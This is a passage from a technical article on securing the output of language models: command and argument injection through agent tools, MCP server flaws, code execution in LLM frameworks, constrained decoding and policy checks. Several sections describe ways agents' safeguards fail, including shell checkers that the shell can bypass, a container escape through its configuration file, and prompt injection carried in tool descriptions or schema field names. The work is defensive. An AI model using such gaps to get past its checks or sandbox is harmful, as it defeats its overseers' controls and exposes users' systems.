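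HackerDNA says the entry fell to tenth place because developers already know how to fix the problem. The ranking is weak evidence for that, since a community vote counted for three-quarters of it and the record of 6,639 classified incidents for one-quarter.

MITRE's broader *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", applies when a product uses a generative AI component that it can't directly control, and doesn't check well enough that the outputs "align with the intended security, content, or privacy policy". A grammar can express only part of such a policy. MITRE suggests running the component without privileges, comparing outputs by meaning, monitoring them with another system and training the model on good and bad examples, but doesn't suggest using a grammar or escaping.

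MITRE discourages analysts from assigning CWE-1426 to real vulnerabilities and directs them to older entries, such as CWE-116 for missing escaping and CWE-94 for output that another component executes. It observes that many reported prompt injections look like ordinary injection, except that the harmful input comes from a model. It gives the example of a chat interface that checked user input but not model output, which led to cross-site scripting.

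Vendors don't always follow this advice. GCVE's *CWE-1426* lists a 2025 flaw in Mattermost, a workplace chat program, which failed to restrict the domains that model output could make it contact. INCIBE lists EchoLeak as command injection, while the GCVE record, which uses Microsoft's data, gives the more general category of injection. Neither label points a developer to the image viewer, which sent the data out by loading a picture, without running a command.

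## Model output in shells and code interpreters

Coding assistants and many other agents act on a computer by sending their output to a shell, which interprets typed commands, or to the interpreter of a language such as Python. Either can usually read, change or delete anything the user's account can access. The possible flaws depend on how much of the command the model supplies.

| What the model supplies | What the tool does with it | Classic flaw |
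|---|---|---|
| One value | Inserts it into a command string for a shell | Command injection |
| One value | Passes it to a program as a separate argument | Argument injection, if the program reads the value as an option |
| The whole command or program | Runs it | None, because there is no fixed text to subvert |

### A file name in a command string

Suppose an assistant has a tool that counts the words in a file. The model supplies the file's name, and the tool adds it to `wc -w`, the Unix command for counting words, and sends the line to a shell. For a file called Q&A.txt, the line is

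```
wc -w Q&A.txt
```

In a shell, an ampersand ends one command and runs it in the background while the shell starts the next. The shell therefore counts the words in a file called Q and tries to run a program called A.txt. This is command injection, although nobody attacked the tool. An attacker who could influence the file name could choose the second command.

The shell also rewrites names that contain no such separator. Under The Open Group's *Shell Command Language*, the standard for Unix shells, a shell divides each line into words and then expands the words in a fixed order before it runs anything. A file called "cost $20.txt" goes through these steps:

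| Step | What follows `wc -w` |
|---|---|
| Divide the line at spaces | `cost` and `$20.txt` |
| Replace variables (`$2` is the second value passed to the shell, here empty) | `cost` and `0.txt` |
| Split the replaced text into further words | No change |
| Replace wildcards with matching file names | No change |
| Remove quotation marks | No change |

The command then looks for two files, "cost" and "0.txt". If both exist, it counts their words and reports no error.

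Quotation marks solve only part of the problem. Double quotes keep the space in the name, but the shell still replaces `$2`. Single quotes preserve every character except the apostrophe, which ends the quotation early in a name like "Ann's notes.txt". According to *Word Splitting*, a page of GNU's manual for the Bash shell, Bash splits the value of an unquoted variable after inserting it, so a script that stores "summer notes.txt" in a variable may pass two file names to the next program. Another part of the script can also change which characters Bash treats as separators.

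### Passing a list instead of a line

Let a be the list of arguments that the tool intends, and u the function that writes the list as a line of text. Let S(s, E) be the list that the shell produces from line s in environment E, which includes the current variables, settings and files. The tool works correctly only if

S(u(a), E) = a, for every list a and environment E

A tool can avoid this condition, because the operating system doesn't need a line of text to start a program. It accepts the arguments as separate strings. Here are both methods in Python:

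```
subprocess.run("wc -w " + name, shell=True)
subprocess.run(["wc", "-w", name])
```

The first version starts a shell, while the second passes three strings to the operating system, and the program receives "cost $20.txt" exactly as the model wrote it. No shell parses the strings, so the tool doesn't need to escape anything. OpenStack's *Use subprocess securely*, a guideline for cloud software developers, recommends the second version. According to the Python documentation, quoted in a bug report by aldwinaldwin (2019), this module never calls a shell unless the developer asks for one.

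Windows is an exception. In *subprocess security considerations needs a Windows-specific exception*, zooba explains that Windows itself may start a shell when the program is a batch file, and the shell then parses the arguments. Python's security team concluded that it couldn't safely detect this case without causing new problems. A tool that must run on Windows should therefore avoid batch files when a model supplies the arguments.

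### Values that a program reads as options

An argument list delivers the value intact, but the receiving program still interprets it. Most command-line programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option. MITRE's *CWE-88*, the catalogue entry for argument injection, gives the example of a tool that lists one file and accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in the file's name. A name made of a hyphen and the right two letters passes the check, but the listing program reads it as two options and lists the directory and everything below it.

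Such a value is a single word in the right place in the shell's grammar, so Su and Wassermann's test for injection would accept it. Its meaning changes in a second language, the program's option syntax, which is different for every program.

MITRE suggests requiring the name to begin with a letter or digit, or placing the argument `--` before it, which many programs treat as the end of the options. A tool can also write `./` before the name of a file in the current directory, so the argument no longer begins with a hyphen.

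A flaw of this kind affected Anthropic's server for git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. The server lets models use git through the MCP standard. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), two of the server's tools passed values to git unchecked, and git treated values that looked like options as options. A tool for comparing versions could therefore overwrite files. The marker `--` wouldn't have fixed this, because git uses it to separate versions from file names, and this value was a version. Anthropic's fix rejects any value that begins with a hyphen, then uses git to check that the value names a real version. In September 2026, OSV's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* (2026) described the same mistake in another MCP server for git.

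Analysts often confuse argument injection with command injection. MITRE's record (2025) classifies Anthropic's flaw as argument injection. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) classifies it as command injection and rates it critical, while INCIBE gives it a medium score of 6.3. A developer who sees the label "command injection" may switch to an argument list, which would not fix this flaw.

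### Flaws in MCP servers

An MCP server describes its tools to a model and runs them when the model calls them. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, July 2026) draws on the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 popular projects and on 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Of these vulnerabilities, 35 came from the US government's database and 18 from problem reports on the same 100 projects.

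Command injection accounted for 27 of the 53 flaws and path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) for nine. In all, 43 were what the researchers call taint-style vulnerabilities, in which an untrusted value reaches a dangerous operation without an adequate check. Only 5% of the tools in the first collection were built to run terminal commands. This suggests that many of the 27 command injection flaws were in tools with some other purpose, whose developers used a shell for convenience, although the flaws from the government database could also come from servers outside the 100 projects.

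Repairs changed 204 lines of code on average, although a few large rewrites could account for much of that. Developers took an average of 37 days to fix a reported flaw. Of the 41 classified repairs, 19 replaced the unsafe code with a safer implementation, 17 cleaned the input, three removed the feature and two isolated it. Four of the repaired servers were still exploitable.

He et al. found a similar pattern in 24 MCP vulnerabilities, classing seven as command injection. This is weak confirmation, because both teams searched public vulnerability records up to February 2026 and must have counted many of the same flaws. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a broader study of security advisories on GitHub, also found that code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialisation were the most common classes.

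*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for unknown flaws. It traces values from an MCP tool's parameters to dangerous operations in the source code, then has a model call the tool to confirm that the flaw is real. The scanner checked 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 new flaws. One was in bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop computer. Bytebot's file-writing tool inserted the destination path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights, and nothing in the tool's description revealed this.

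One in 376 is a minimum, because the scan covered only command injection, path traversal and requests to internal addresses. In a test on 130 servers with known flaws, the tool missed ten. Only 63 of these flaws came from earlier public records. The researchers' own discoveries had received 67 CVE numbers, so the other 67 flaws may be the ones the tool had already found and would be expected to find again. If so, the fairer miss rate is ten out of 63, or 16%.

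### Warnings in place of repairs

Shi and colleagues propose a defence called SpellSmith, which leaves the server's code alone. It adds warnings to each tool's description about which parameters are risky and which requests the model should refuse. Before each call, it also asks the model to reconsider whether the call is safe. The researchers tested it with GPT-4o on 792 attack prompts. The table shows the share of prompts that succeeded at least once:

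| Description of the tool | Without the second look | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9% | 3.2% |
| General warning | 28.4% | 1.5% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Warning about the identified flaw | 9.1% | 0.1% |

The bottom right figure represents a single prompt. When warned about the wrong flaw, the model let through only four attacks, so the precise diagnosis added little, and most of the benefit came from making the model more cautious. The experiments used only attacks, so they don't show how many legitimate calls a more cautious model would refuse. They also tested only one model, from 2024.

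SpellSmith could help a user who can't change a vulnerable server. But it relies on the model to recognise bad input, even though the model's own output is the untrusted input, and the flaw remains for any program that calls the server without the warnings. Sun and colleagues found that models often sanitised suspicious values without being asked, but still confirmed all 106 flaws through a model. Passing the command as an argument list instead of a shell string prevents shell injection whatever the prompt.

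### When the model writes the whole program

A data assistant may answer "Which month had the highest sales?" by writing a short Python program and running it on the user's spreadsheet. As with whole database queries, no fixed text surrounds the program, so the definitions of injection don't help. Sun and colleagues therefore don't count a tool as vulnerable if its purpose is to run arbitrary commands.

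The earlier *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) took the opposite view. It called a framework function vulnerable if the function takes a user's input, involves a model, and eventually runs code that came from the user or the model. RCE, or remote code execution, means that an outsider runs code on somebody else's computer. Both views can be right, depending on where the code runs and who can request it. An assistant that runs on an analyst's own laptop and reads only the analyst's own files is meant to run generated code. But if a public website runs generated code on its server, any visitor can ask for a program that reads the site's passwords.

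A tool called LLMSmith traces call paths backwards through a framework's source code, from functions that execute code to those that application developers call. In 11 frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, it found 51 such paths and 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed remote code execution. The usual cause was that the framework ran code written by the model without checking or isolating it. One vulnerability was instead a classic flaw, a call to eval in LangChain's code for loading prompts from files, similar to the later one in vLLM's parser.

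The researchers then tested 51 public applications and succeeded against 17, taking full control of the server in 14 cases. They had looked for applications that probably ran generated code, so the success rate of one in three doesn't apply to applications in general. But 13 of the 51 were broken and ten couldn't run code. Excluding these, the attacks worked on 17 of 28.

The rate was 58% for applications with public source code and 11% for the rest. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to what attackers can learn from the code. But they had chosen the public applications because those called a vulnerable function, while nine of the 27 others couldn't run code. Keeping the source code private may therefore have protected applications less than the figures suggest.

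These results describe the frameworks of 2023 and early 2024, and several developers added warnings or fixes after the reports. The study's comparison of protections is still useful. One framework limited generated code to certain keywords and functions, but the researchers found ways around this. Two applications instead ran the code in the user's browser, which kept it off the server.

### Checking arbitrary shell text

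Many coding agents place a checker in front of the shell. It lets commands run if they look harmless, and blocks the others or asks the user about them. The checker is a second parser for the shell's language, so it has to interpret every line as the shell does. Making two parsers agree is hard even for a format as simple as JSON.

The checker also has less information than the shell, because it reads only the line s, while the command that runs depends on S(s, E). For example, `wc -w *.txt` may refer to two files when the checker reads it and three when the shell runs it, if another program saves a .txt file in between. Variables get their first values from the environment, and a user can redefine a familiar command name to run something else. The shell can also insert the output of one command into another, so part of the final text may not exist until the first command has run. By Rice's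 theorem, no checker can predict that output for every program.

Even a checker that always produced the right list of arguments would have to know the options of every program it allows. For example, in Anthropic's git server, an option turned a command for comparing versions into one that overwrote files.

SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* reports that researchers at Adversa AI found a mismatch between the checker and the shell in ten of eleven open-source agents that were popular in May 2026.

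### Choosing a remedy

The most reliable remedy is a narrow tool that doesn't run commands. The word counter can open the file and count the words in its own code. A tool's parameters should also be as narrow as possible because, as Poll observes, an interface that accepts a string often introduces a whole new language. Sun and colleagues found a tool that took a project number from a web address and put it in a file path without checking that it was a number. If the tool had required an integer, the model could not have supplied a path. When a tool does need a path, He and colleagues advise checking it in the same normalised form that the tool will use.

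A tool that has to start another program should pass it an argument list by default. This doesn't reduce flexibility, but the developer still has to keep values from being interpreted as options and check which files they name.

If the model needs to write commands itself, the application can define a small language and reject everything else:

```
command → program | command " " word
program → "ls" | "wc -w" | "head"
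word    → first | word other
first   → letter | digit
other   → letter | digit | "." | "_" | "-"
```

This language is regular, so a simple pattern can recognise it. The developer supplies the only option, since a word can't begin with a hyphen. A word also can't contain a slash, so it can name only something in the current directory, although a link there may lead elsewhere. The application splits an accepted line at the spaces and passes the list to the operating system without using a shell, so no second parser can interpret the line differently from the checker.

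Such a grammar rejects "cost $20.txt" and "Ann's notes.txt", which are legitimate file names. A structured tool call, with the file name in its own field, could accept both. The grammar also excludes loops and pipes. A developer can add pipes, which send one program's output to another, and have the application connect the programs itself, but each addition needs the same care. The approach is of limited use for a coding agent, because the command that runs a project's tests may be two words long and still execute any code in the project.

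Code of that kind needs isolation. A sandbox restricts what a program can do while it runs, so its protection doesn't depend on predicting the program's behavior from its text. If the operating system blocks access to a file, the block holds however the program arrived at the request. A list of permitted keywords lacks this advantage because it still relies on judging arbitrary programs by their text.

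Liu and colleagues describe several forms of isolation. Linux can limit a process's system calls, memory and running time. Hosted sandboxes run the code on a separate machine. Pyodide, a version of Python for browsers, runs it on the user's machine, but it supports fewer libraries and can be slow to load at first. It also moves the risk from the server to the user. If a stranger's spreadsheet influenced the code, the page has to prevent it from accessing the user's login.

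A sandbox protects only what is outside it. Bytebot ran in a container, a common form of isolation, and the flaw gave an attacker full control inside it. The damage depends on which files, passwords and network connections the container can access. Auto-GPT, an early agent, also used containers, but an earlier flaw let code escape by changing the container's configuration file, so the code must not be able to change that file. For the sales question, the sandbox needs a copy of one spreadsheet but no passwords or network connection, and the application can delete the sandbox after getting the answer. The application still has to check the answer like any other model output.

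## Restricting the language a model can write

A consumer that checks commands against a small grammar rejects a bad line after the model has written it. Constrained decoding applies the grammar during generation, so the model can't finish a bad line.

### One step of constrained decoding

At each step a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and separate sampling code picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before that choice. Let x be the text so far, V the vocabulary and L the language that the grammar defines. The permitted tokens are

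c(x) = { v ∈ V : xvy ∈ L for some string y }

so a token passes if some continuation y would complete a valid string. The engine that enforces the grammar repeats five steps:

1. It updates its record of the grammar's state with the latest token.
2. It finds the tokens that the grammar permits in that state.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which engineers call masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
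5. It samples a token from the result.

Take the small weather grammar, which allows forecasts of one to seven days, and suppose the model has written "weather paris " so far. It considers three tokens:

| Token | Model's probability | Permitted? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.6 | No | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |

After the digit, the grammar permits only the token that ends the output, so the model can't add "please".

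### Finding the permitted tokens quickly

The simplest engine tests every token in the vocabulary at every step. This is slow because GPT-2 already had 50,257 tokens, and some recent models have more than 200,000. Researchers had masked tokens before 2023, but the modern form of the technique goes back to *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023), which replaced the repeated tests with an index. Before generation starts, the method lists the permitted tokens for each state of a regular expression. The engine then only looks up the current state, and the average lookup time doesn't grow with the vocabulary. Willard and Louf released the method in a library called Outlines.

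They illustrate it with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the index contains every token except "A". If the model writes ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so the index for the new state contains only "42" and "1".

Tokens complicate this because their boundaries don't match those of the grammar's symbols. In another of Willard and Louf's examples, the start of a Python function, "def foo():", is split into tokens that include "oo(", which finishes the function's name and opens its parameter list. One token earlier, after "def f", the name may or may not be complete, so the engine has to allow for both cases.

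Nesting makes the problem harder because whether a token is valid can depend on what came before it. In JSON, a token made of two closing braces is valid only if enough objects are open, which the engine has to read from the parser's stack. Many engines therefore still run a parser on some tokens at every step. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong et al., 2026) proves that the stacks from which a parser accepts a given token always form a regular language, so a finite-state machine can read the stack once and return the complete list of permitted tokens. In the paper's tests, this method computed masks faster than earlier engines did, by up to 700 times for programming languages and up to 30 times for JSON with a schema. Complex grammars need a lot of preparation first, though users can share the results.

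Some engines are faster because they are less accurate. Li and colleagues note that Syncode considers only the first two grammar symbols in each token, so it lets some invalid tokens through.

### When masking leads the model astray

An engine masks one token at a time without considering how likely the model is to produce a valid ending. Suppose a weather service covers only San Jose and Oakland, and a user asks about San Francisco. The model gives "San" a probability of 0.9 and "Oakland" 0.1, and the grammar permits both. After "San", the model gives "Francisco" 0.99 and "Jose" 0.01, but the grammar permits only "Jose".

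| City | Model's probability for the whole name | Result of masking | Model's preference among valid names |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 90% | 8% |
| Oakland | 0.1 | 10% | 92% |

Masking therefore nearly always produces the city to which the model assigned the lower probability. "Grammar-aligned" methods aim instead to sample from the distribution in the last column. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) says that doing this exactly is intractable, so these methods approximate it. Neither column helps this user, who needs the schema to include a value for "city not covered".

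### Prompting, JSON mode and schema enforcement

Developers can get JSON from a hosted model in three ways:

| Method | What the provider guarantees |
|---|---|
| Asking for JSON in the prompt | Nothing |
| JSON mode | Valid JSON, with any fields |
| Schema enforcement | JSON that matches a supported schema, with some exceptions |

JSON mode still depends on the prompt. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide explains that a model in this mode may write spaces until it reaches the token limit if the prompt doesn't tell it to produce JSON. JSON permits any amount of space between symbols, so the output never breaks the grammar. OpenAI's service now refuses a JSON mode request if the word "JSON" doesn't appear in the prompt.

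Anthropic promises that schema enforcement produces valid JSON with all the required fields and the right types, and OpenAI makes a similar promise. In its *Structured outputs* guide, Google promises syntactically correct JSON that follows the schema, but tells developers to "always validate values in your application".

Refusals and truncation are the main exceptions to the guarantee that output will match the schema. If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal may not match the schema, but the HTTP status code still indicates success. An application that checks only that code will pass the refusal to its JSON parser. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field. Neither provider's guarantee covers output cut off at the token limit.

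Anthropic documents a less obvious exception, in which Claude may change the capitalisation of a permitted value. If a schema lists "Conversation topic 3", Claude may return "Conversation Topic 3", with no error or special stop reason. An application that compares the strings exactly will fail to find the topic, so Anthropic recommends ignoring capitalisation.

Providers also support only part of JSON Schema, and not the same part:

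| Schema feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest permitted number | No | Yes | Yes |
| Longest permitted list | No | Yes | Yes |
| Text that must match a pattern | Simple patterns | Yes | Not listed |
| Optional fields | Up to 24 per request | Only as fields that may be null | Yes |

Schema coverage varies enough between engines that a 2025 benchmark, JSONSchemaBench, measures it. According to *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), JSONSchemaBench runs about 10,000 real schemas through six engines and scores coverage and efficiency, but not whether the values are correct.

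A client library can remove an unsupported rule without the developer noticing. Suppose a shop's schema limits an order to 10 lamps. If the developer sends this schema directly to Anthropic's service, the service returns an error. But most of Anthropic's client libraries remove the limit, add it to the field's description as advice to the model, and send the simpler schema. The engine then enforces only that the quantity is an integer. Some of the libraries check the answer against the original schema, but a developer using one that doesn't may believe the engine prevents an order for 12 lamps.

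### Whether the consumer still needs a recogniser

OpenAI lists "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses" among the benefits of schema enforcement, but in the same guide it tells developers to handle refusals and incomplete objects. A consumer should keep its own recogniser, because the set of strings the provider guarantees differs from the set the application needs. The enforced schema may omit the lamp limit, and it usually can't express a rule that compares two fields.

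The guarantee also applies to the tokens that leave the model rather than to the input the tool receives, and a gateway or client library may parse and rewrite the tokens in between. Some calls may not have passed through the engine at all. Anthropic enforces schemas for at most 20 tools per request and suggests reserving enforcement for critical tools, so an application with 30 tools will receive both constrained and unconstrained calls.

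In terms of the robustness principle, constrained decoding makes the sender conservative, but the receiver must still be definite about what it accepts. One definition can serve both, and OpenAI advises developers to generate the schema and the program's data types from it so that they can't diverge. With constrained decoding in place, the recogniser should rarely reject anything. Each rejection is worth investigating because it probably means a truncated answer, a refusal or a fault in the engine.

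### The dispute over answer quality

Developers disagree about whether constraints make answers worse. In December 2025 Lijin argued in *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence* that they often do. Lijin works for the company behind BAML, whose Schema-Aligned Parsing is an alternative to constrained decoding. In the main example, GPT-5.2 read a receipt for 0.46 units of bananas and returned a quantity of 1 with OpenAI's schema enforcement, but 0.46 in free text.

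Lijin's published code weakens the comparison. Only the free-text prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning first, so the two calls differed in more than the constraint. The schema also declared the quantity as a decimal number, so the grammar permitted 0.46.

Two of Lijin's other examples are stronger. If a schema requires an integer, a model that would have written 51.7 has to stop at 51, though 52 is closer. If somebody uploads a photograph of an elephant instead of a receipt, a schema with no way to report an error forces the model to invent a receipt. After criticism, Lijin conceded that the original headline went too far but kept the narrower claim that constraints can turn visible parsing errors into wrong answers that nobody notices.

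Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't reduce the chance of a correct answer under certain conditions. Let Y* be the correct answer, made of T tokens, and let Zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t along the way to it. Then

P(Y* with masking) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × ... × Z_T) ≥ P(Y*)

because each Zₜ is at most 1. In the weather example Z was 0.4, and the probability of "3" rose from 0.3 to 0.75. The proof assumes that the correct answer is in the language and that any reasoning before it stays the same. The request for San Francisco breaks the first assumption, as does the elephant. If the grammar also restricts the reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues show that accuracy may go up or down.

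Their experiments are consistent with the proof. In one, six models reasoned freely about a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, and a second model extracted the answers. Constraining only the extraction raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. When the models had to reason inside constrained JSON, the results depended heavily on the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 27 points.

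Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, using ten models and four formats. These are their results for competition mathematics in JSON:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 67.4% | 55.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 74.9% | 68.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | 86.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.9% | 88.4% | 91.1% |
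| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.8% | 92.9% | 94.8% |

Across the open models and all the formats, the request alone lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and masking lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from the prompt. That is true on average, but masking roughly doubled the loss for the two smallest models in this table. GPT-5.4 nano also lost far more under some other constraints, including 59.4 points on the same mathematics in XML.

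Other researchers blame the constraint itself. According to Nguyen and colleagues, *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) attributes the loss to shifts in the model's probabilities when a format is enforced, and its method lets the model reason freely before a second step formats the answer. The paper's constrained baseline for school mathematics already had a field for a list of steps, so the models had room to reason there too. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that following a schema can be a substantial part of the work for a model with fewer than three billion parameters.

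Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. When Lee and colleagues couldn't parse an output, they searched its text for the answer and gave credit if it was right. Nguyen and colleagues counted as wrong any answer their parser couldn't extract, which favours constraints. The second rule is closer to the behaviour of a strict consumer, which rejects any output it can't parse.

Both teams find that models do better if they reason before they format. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy with a second call that only reformats the answer, or with a model that thinks before it replies. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) lets the model reason and format in one call by turning the grammar on only when the model writes a trigger token, which adds 5 to 20 tokens. A schema can accidentally undo this benefit. Claude writes required fields before optional ones, so if the answer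 is required and the explanation is optional, it writes the answer first.

### Schemas and grammars as inputs

A schema that comes from a customer or a third-party tool is untrusted input too, and the engine has to parse it. XGrammar, which vLLM uses by default to enforce schemas, has had several flaws that let such input stop a service:

| Published | What the input did | Severity |
|---|---|---|
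| April 2025 | Many short requests with new schemas filled the server's memory, because XGrammar kept every compiled grammar | Not given here |
| September 2025 | Grammars of more than 100,000 characters took extremely long to process | 6.9 (medium) |
| March 2026 | Deeply nested grammars crashed the program | 8.7 (high) |

GitLab's *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9* (2025) describes the memory flaw, OSV's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025) describes the slow grammars, and OSV's *CVE-2026-25048* (2026) describes the crash. None of these flaws let an attacker read data. They matter most to companies that run models for many customers, because one customer's schema can interrupt service for everyone. An application that uses only its own fixed schema is much less exposed.

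The remedy is to apply the LangSec rule to the schema and limit its size and depth before compiling it. OpenAI allows at most 10 levels of nesting and 5,000 fields. Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields and says each one roughly doubles part of the compiled grammar. If all 24 doubled the same part, it would grow by a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million, so Anthropic also stops any compilation after 180 seconds.

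The model also reads the schema. Anthropic adds a description of the expected format to the prompt, and *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) treats field names as a way to instruct the model. A field name from an untrusted tool can therefore carry a prompt injection, even if the schema is small and compiles correctly.

### Choosing the least expressive format

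The developer usually decides what language the model has to write, and should choose the least expressive one that meets the application's needs. If the weather service covers eight cities, offers forecasts of one to seven days and has one yes-or-no option, there are 8 × 7 × 2 = 112 possible requests. Even an attacker with full control of the model can only choose among those 112. If the city is free text, the number of possible requests is practically unlimited, and the code behind the tool has to handle all of them.

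Many tool calls can be recognised by a simpler parser than JSON as a whole requires. A schema that doesn't contain itself limits how deeply objects can nest, so a finite-state machine is enough to recognise it. Outlines compiles schemas into such machines, according to *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026). If the grammar also fixes the order of the fields and includes each one once, the model can't write the lamp order with two quantities.

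A language can be simple and still dangerous, as when a tool's only command deletes every file. A format can also be too narrow, as the San Francisco request showed.

### CBCL

O'Connor designed CBCL, a message language that agents can extend with new kinds of message while keeping it in the deterministic context-free class. O'Connor chose that class because regular languages can't express one message nested inside another, and general context-free languages can be ambiguous.

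A basic message looks like this:

```
(tell @bob "The meeting is at 3pm")
```

An agent can define a "dialect", a set of new message types that expand into the basic ones. A logistics dialect might define a short message for tracking a parcel, which expands into a "tell" message to the tracking service. Before another agent installs the dialect, it checks three rules:

1. No definition may refer to itself, directly or through other definitions.
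2. The dialect must declare limits, with at most 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters after expansion and one second for verification.
3. The dialect may not redefine the eight basic message types.

These rules limit expansion, but they don't determine how hard the messages are to parse. Combining two deterministic context-free languages can produce one that isn't deterministic. CBCL avoids this by requiring every dialect message to start with the dialect's name, so the parser knows which rules apply before it reads the rest.

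O'Connor proved 176 theorems about the design in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They show that the parser accepts exactly the messages in the grammar, that it always finishes, and that installing a dialect that follows the rules keeps the language deterministic context-free. Lean also produced a working parser from the proofs. O'Connor tested the faster version for everyday use, about 11,000 lines of Rust, against the verified parser but didn't prove it correct. The Rust version handles a simple message in less than a microsecond, so the check adds little delay.

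Because of this restriction, a CBCL dialect can't add up the lines of an invoice or check that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation, so the application has to do both. CBCL's parser always separates instructions from data, and O'Connor also argues that this addresses the cause of prompt injection. But a model that reads the quoted sentence in a "tell" message can still mistake it for an instruction.

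### Verified parsers and the cost of LangSec

LangSec researchers have long asked for parsers that developers can verify, but few projects had the resources for the proofs. AI systems now do part of this work. O'Connor used AI assistants for both the Lean proofs and the code. The LangSec Workshop's *Abstracts* (2026) describe Crane, a Bloomberg project that turns programs verified in the Rocq prover (formerly Coq) into modern C++ so that companies can use verified parsers in existing systems. Its developers use AI agents to speed up work on both Crane and the formal versions of libraries.

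A proof checker examines every step, so a proof written by an AI system needs no more trust than one written by a person. Somebody still has to read the theorem statement. If the grammar mistakenly permits an order for 1,000 lamps, a verified parser will accept that order.

The hardest work is therefore shifting from writing the proof to writing the specification. Julien Vanegue, also of Bloomberg, told the workshop that specifications had become the bottleneck in large-scale proving, and described early experiments in which language models write them. Vanegue warned of circular reasoning when a model derives a specification from the same code the specification is supposed to check, since a bug in the code can then become part of the definition of correct behaviour.

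Tool calls are a favourable case, because the developer has to write a schema anyway and can keep it short enough to review. The consumer's recogniser is probably the best component to verify, because a recogniser for one small language can stay simple, while a decoding engine is large, changes often and has to be fast. A correct recogniser will reject any invalid call that the engine lets through. Neither O'Connor nor the Bloomberg researchers report how many hours their proofs took, so it isn't yet possible to say how much less work verification now takes.

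## Well-formed output that does harm

A verified recogniser establishes that a string belongs to a language, but not that acting on it is a good idea. A shop's AI assistant can write a well-formed refund request for the wrong customer, and every parser in the system will read it the same way.

### Validity, policy and intent

A consumer can ask three questions about an output before acting on it:

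1. Validity: is the string s in the language L?
2. Policy: does the parsed value v satisfy a stated rule P(v, e), where e is what the application knows at that moment, such as who has logged in?
3. Intent: is this action what the user wanted?

Code can answer the first question from the string alone and the second by also using the application's records. The third question has no definition that code can check, and the application's only evidence of what the user wanted is usually a sentence or two of English.

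All three outputs in this table are valid:

| Output | A policy that stops it | A case that this policy misses |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 refund to the wrong customer | The order must belong to the logged-in customer | An employee, who may refund anyone, meant another customer |
| A correct query that deletes bookings | The tool may only read | A manager, whose tool may also delete, meant other bookings |
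| A command to install a package that doesn't exist | The package must be on an approved list | The model picks an approved package that does the wrong job |

Whether a check stops a harmful refund depends on the rule the developer writes. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example for Amazon's agent platform. The English version allows only John to process refunds, and only of $500 or less. The code requires the amount to be less than 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. Neither version restricts who receives the money, so John's assistant could send $40 to anybody. The limit also applies to each call separately, so it allows ten refunds of $400. Preventing that would require a running total.

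In a chat with customers, the application can use a policy to check that the model acts for the right customer. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking for the user's credentials when the model tries to act, or restricting the session to that user's data. Neither measure helps when an employee asks for a refund for Ann Lee and the shop has two customers with that name. The application can show the employee the address and the order before it pays, but the employee has to notice if the model chose the wrong customer.

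### Policies that a program can decide

Amazon's example uses Cedar, a small language for rules about who may do what to which resource, and under what conditions. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a tool that translates sets of Cedar policies into formulas for a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical constraints. The solver looks for a request that one set allows and the other doesn't. If there is none, the two sets are equivalent. Given both versions of the refund rule, it would find the refund of exactly $500. LangSec likewise limits the complexity of input languages so that equivalence can be checked.

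Even a decidable policy language can behave in ways its users don't expect. Cedar, for example, ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. If that policy is a prohibition, a request it should have blocked may go through.

Limits on amounts, lists of permitted operations and comparisons between fields are all easy to decide, because the checker only has to look at a finite value. Programs are different, because Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for predicting their behaviour. The reason is easy to see for deletion. Let p be any program that never touches the database, and consider

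```
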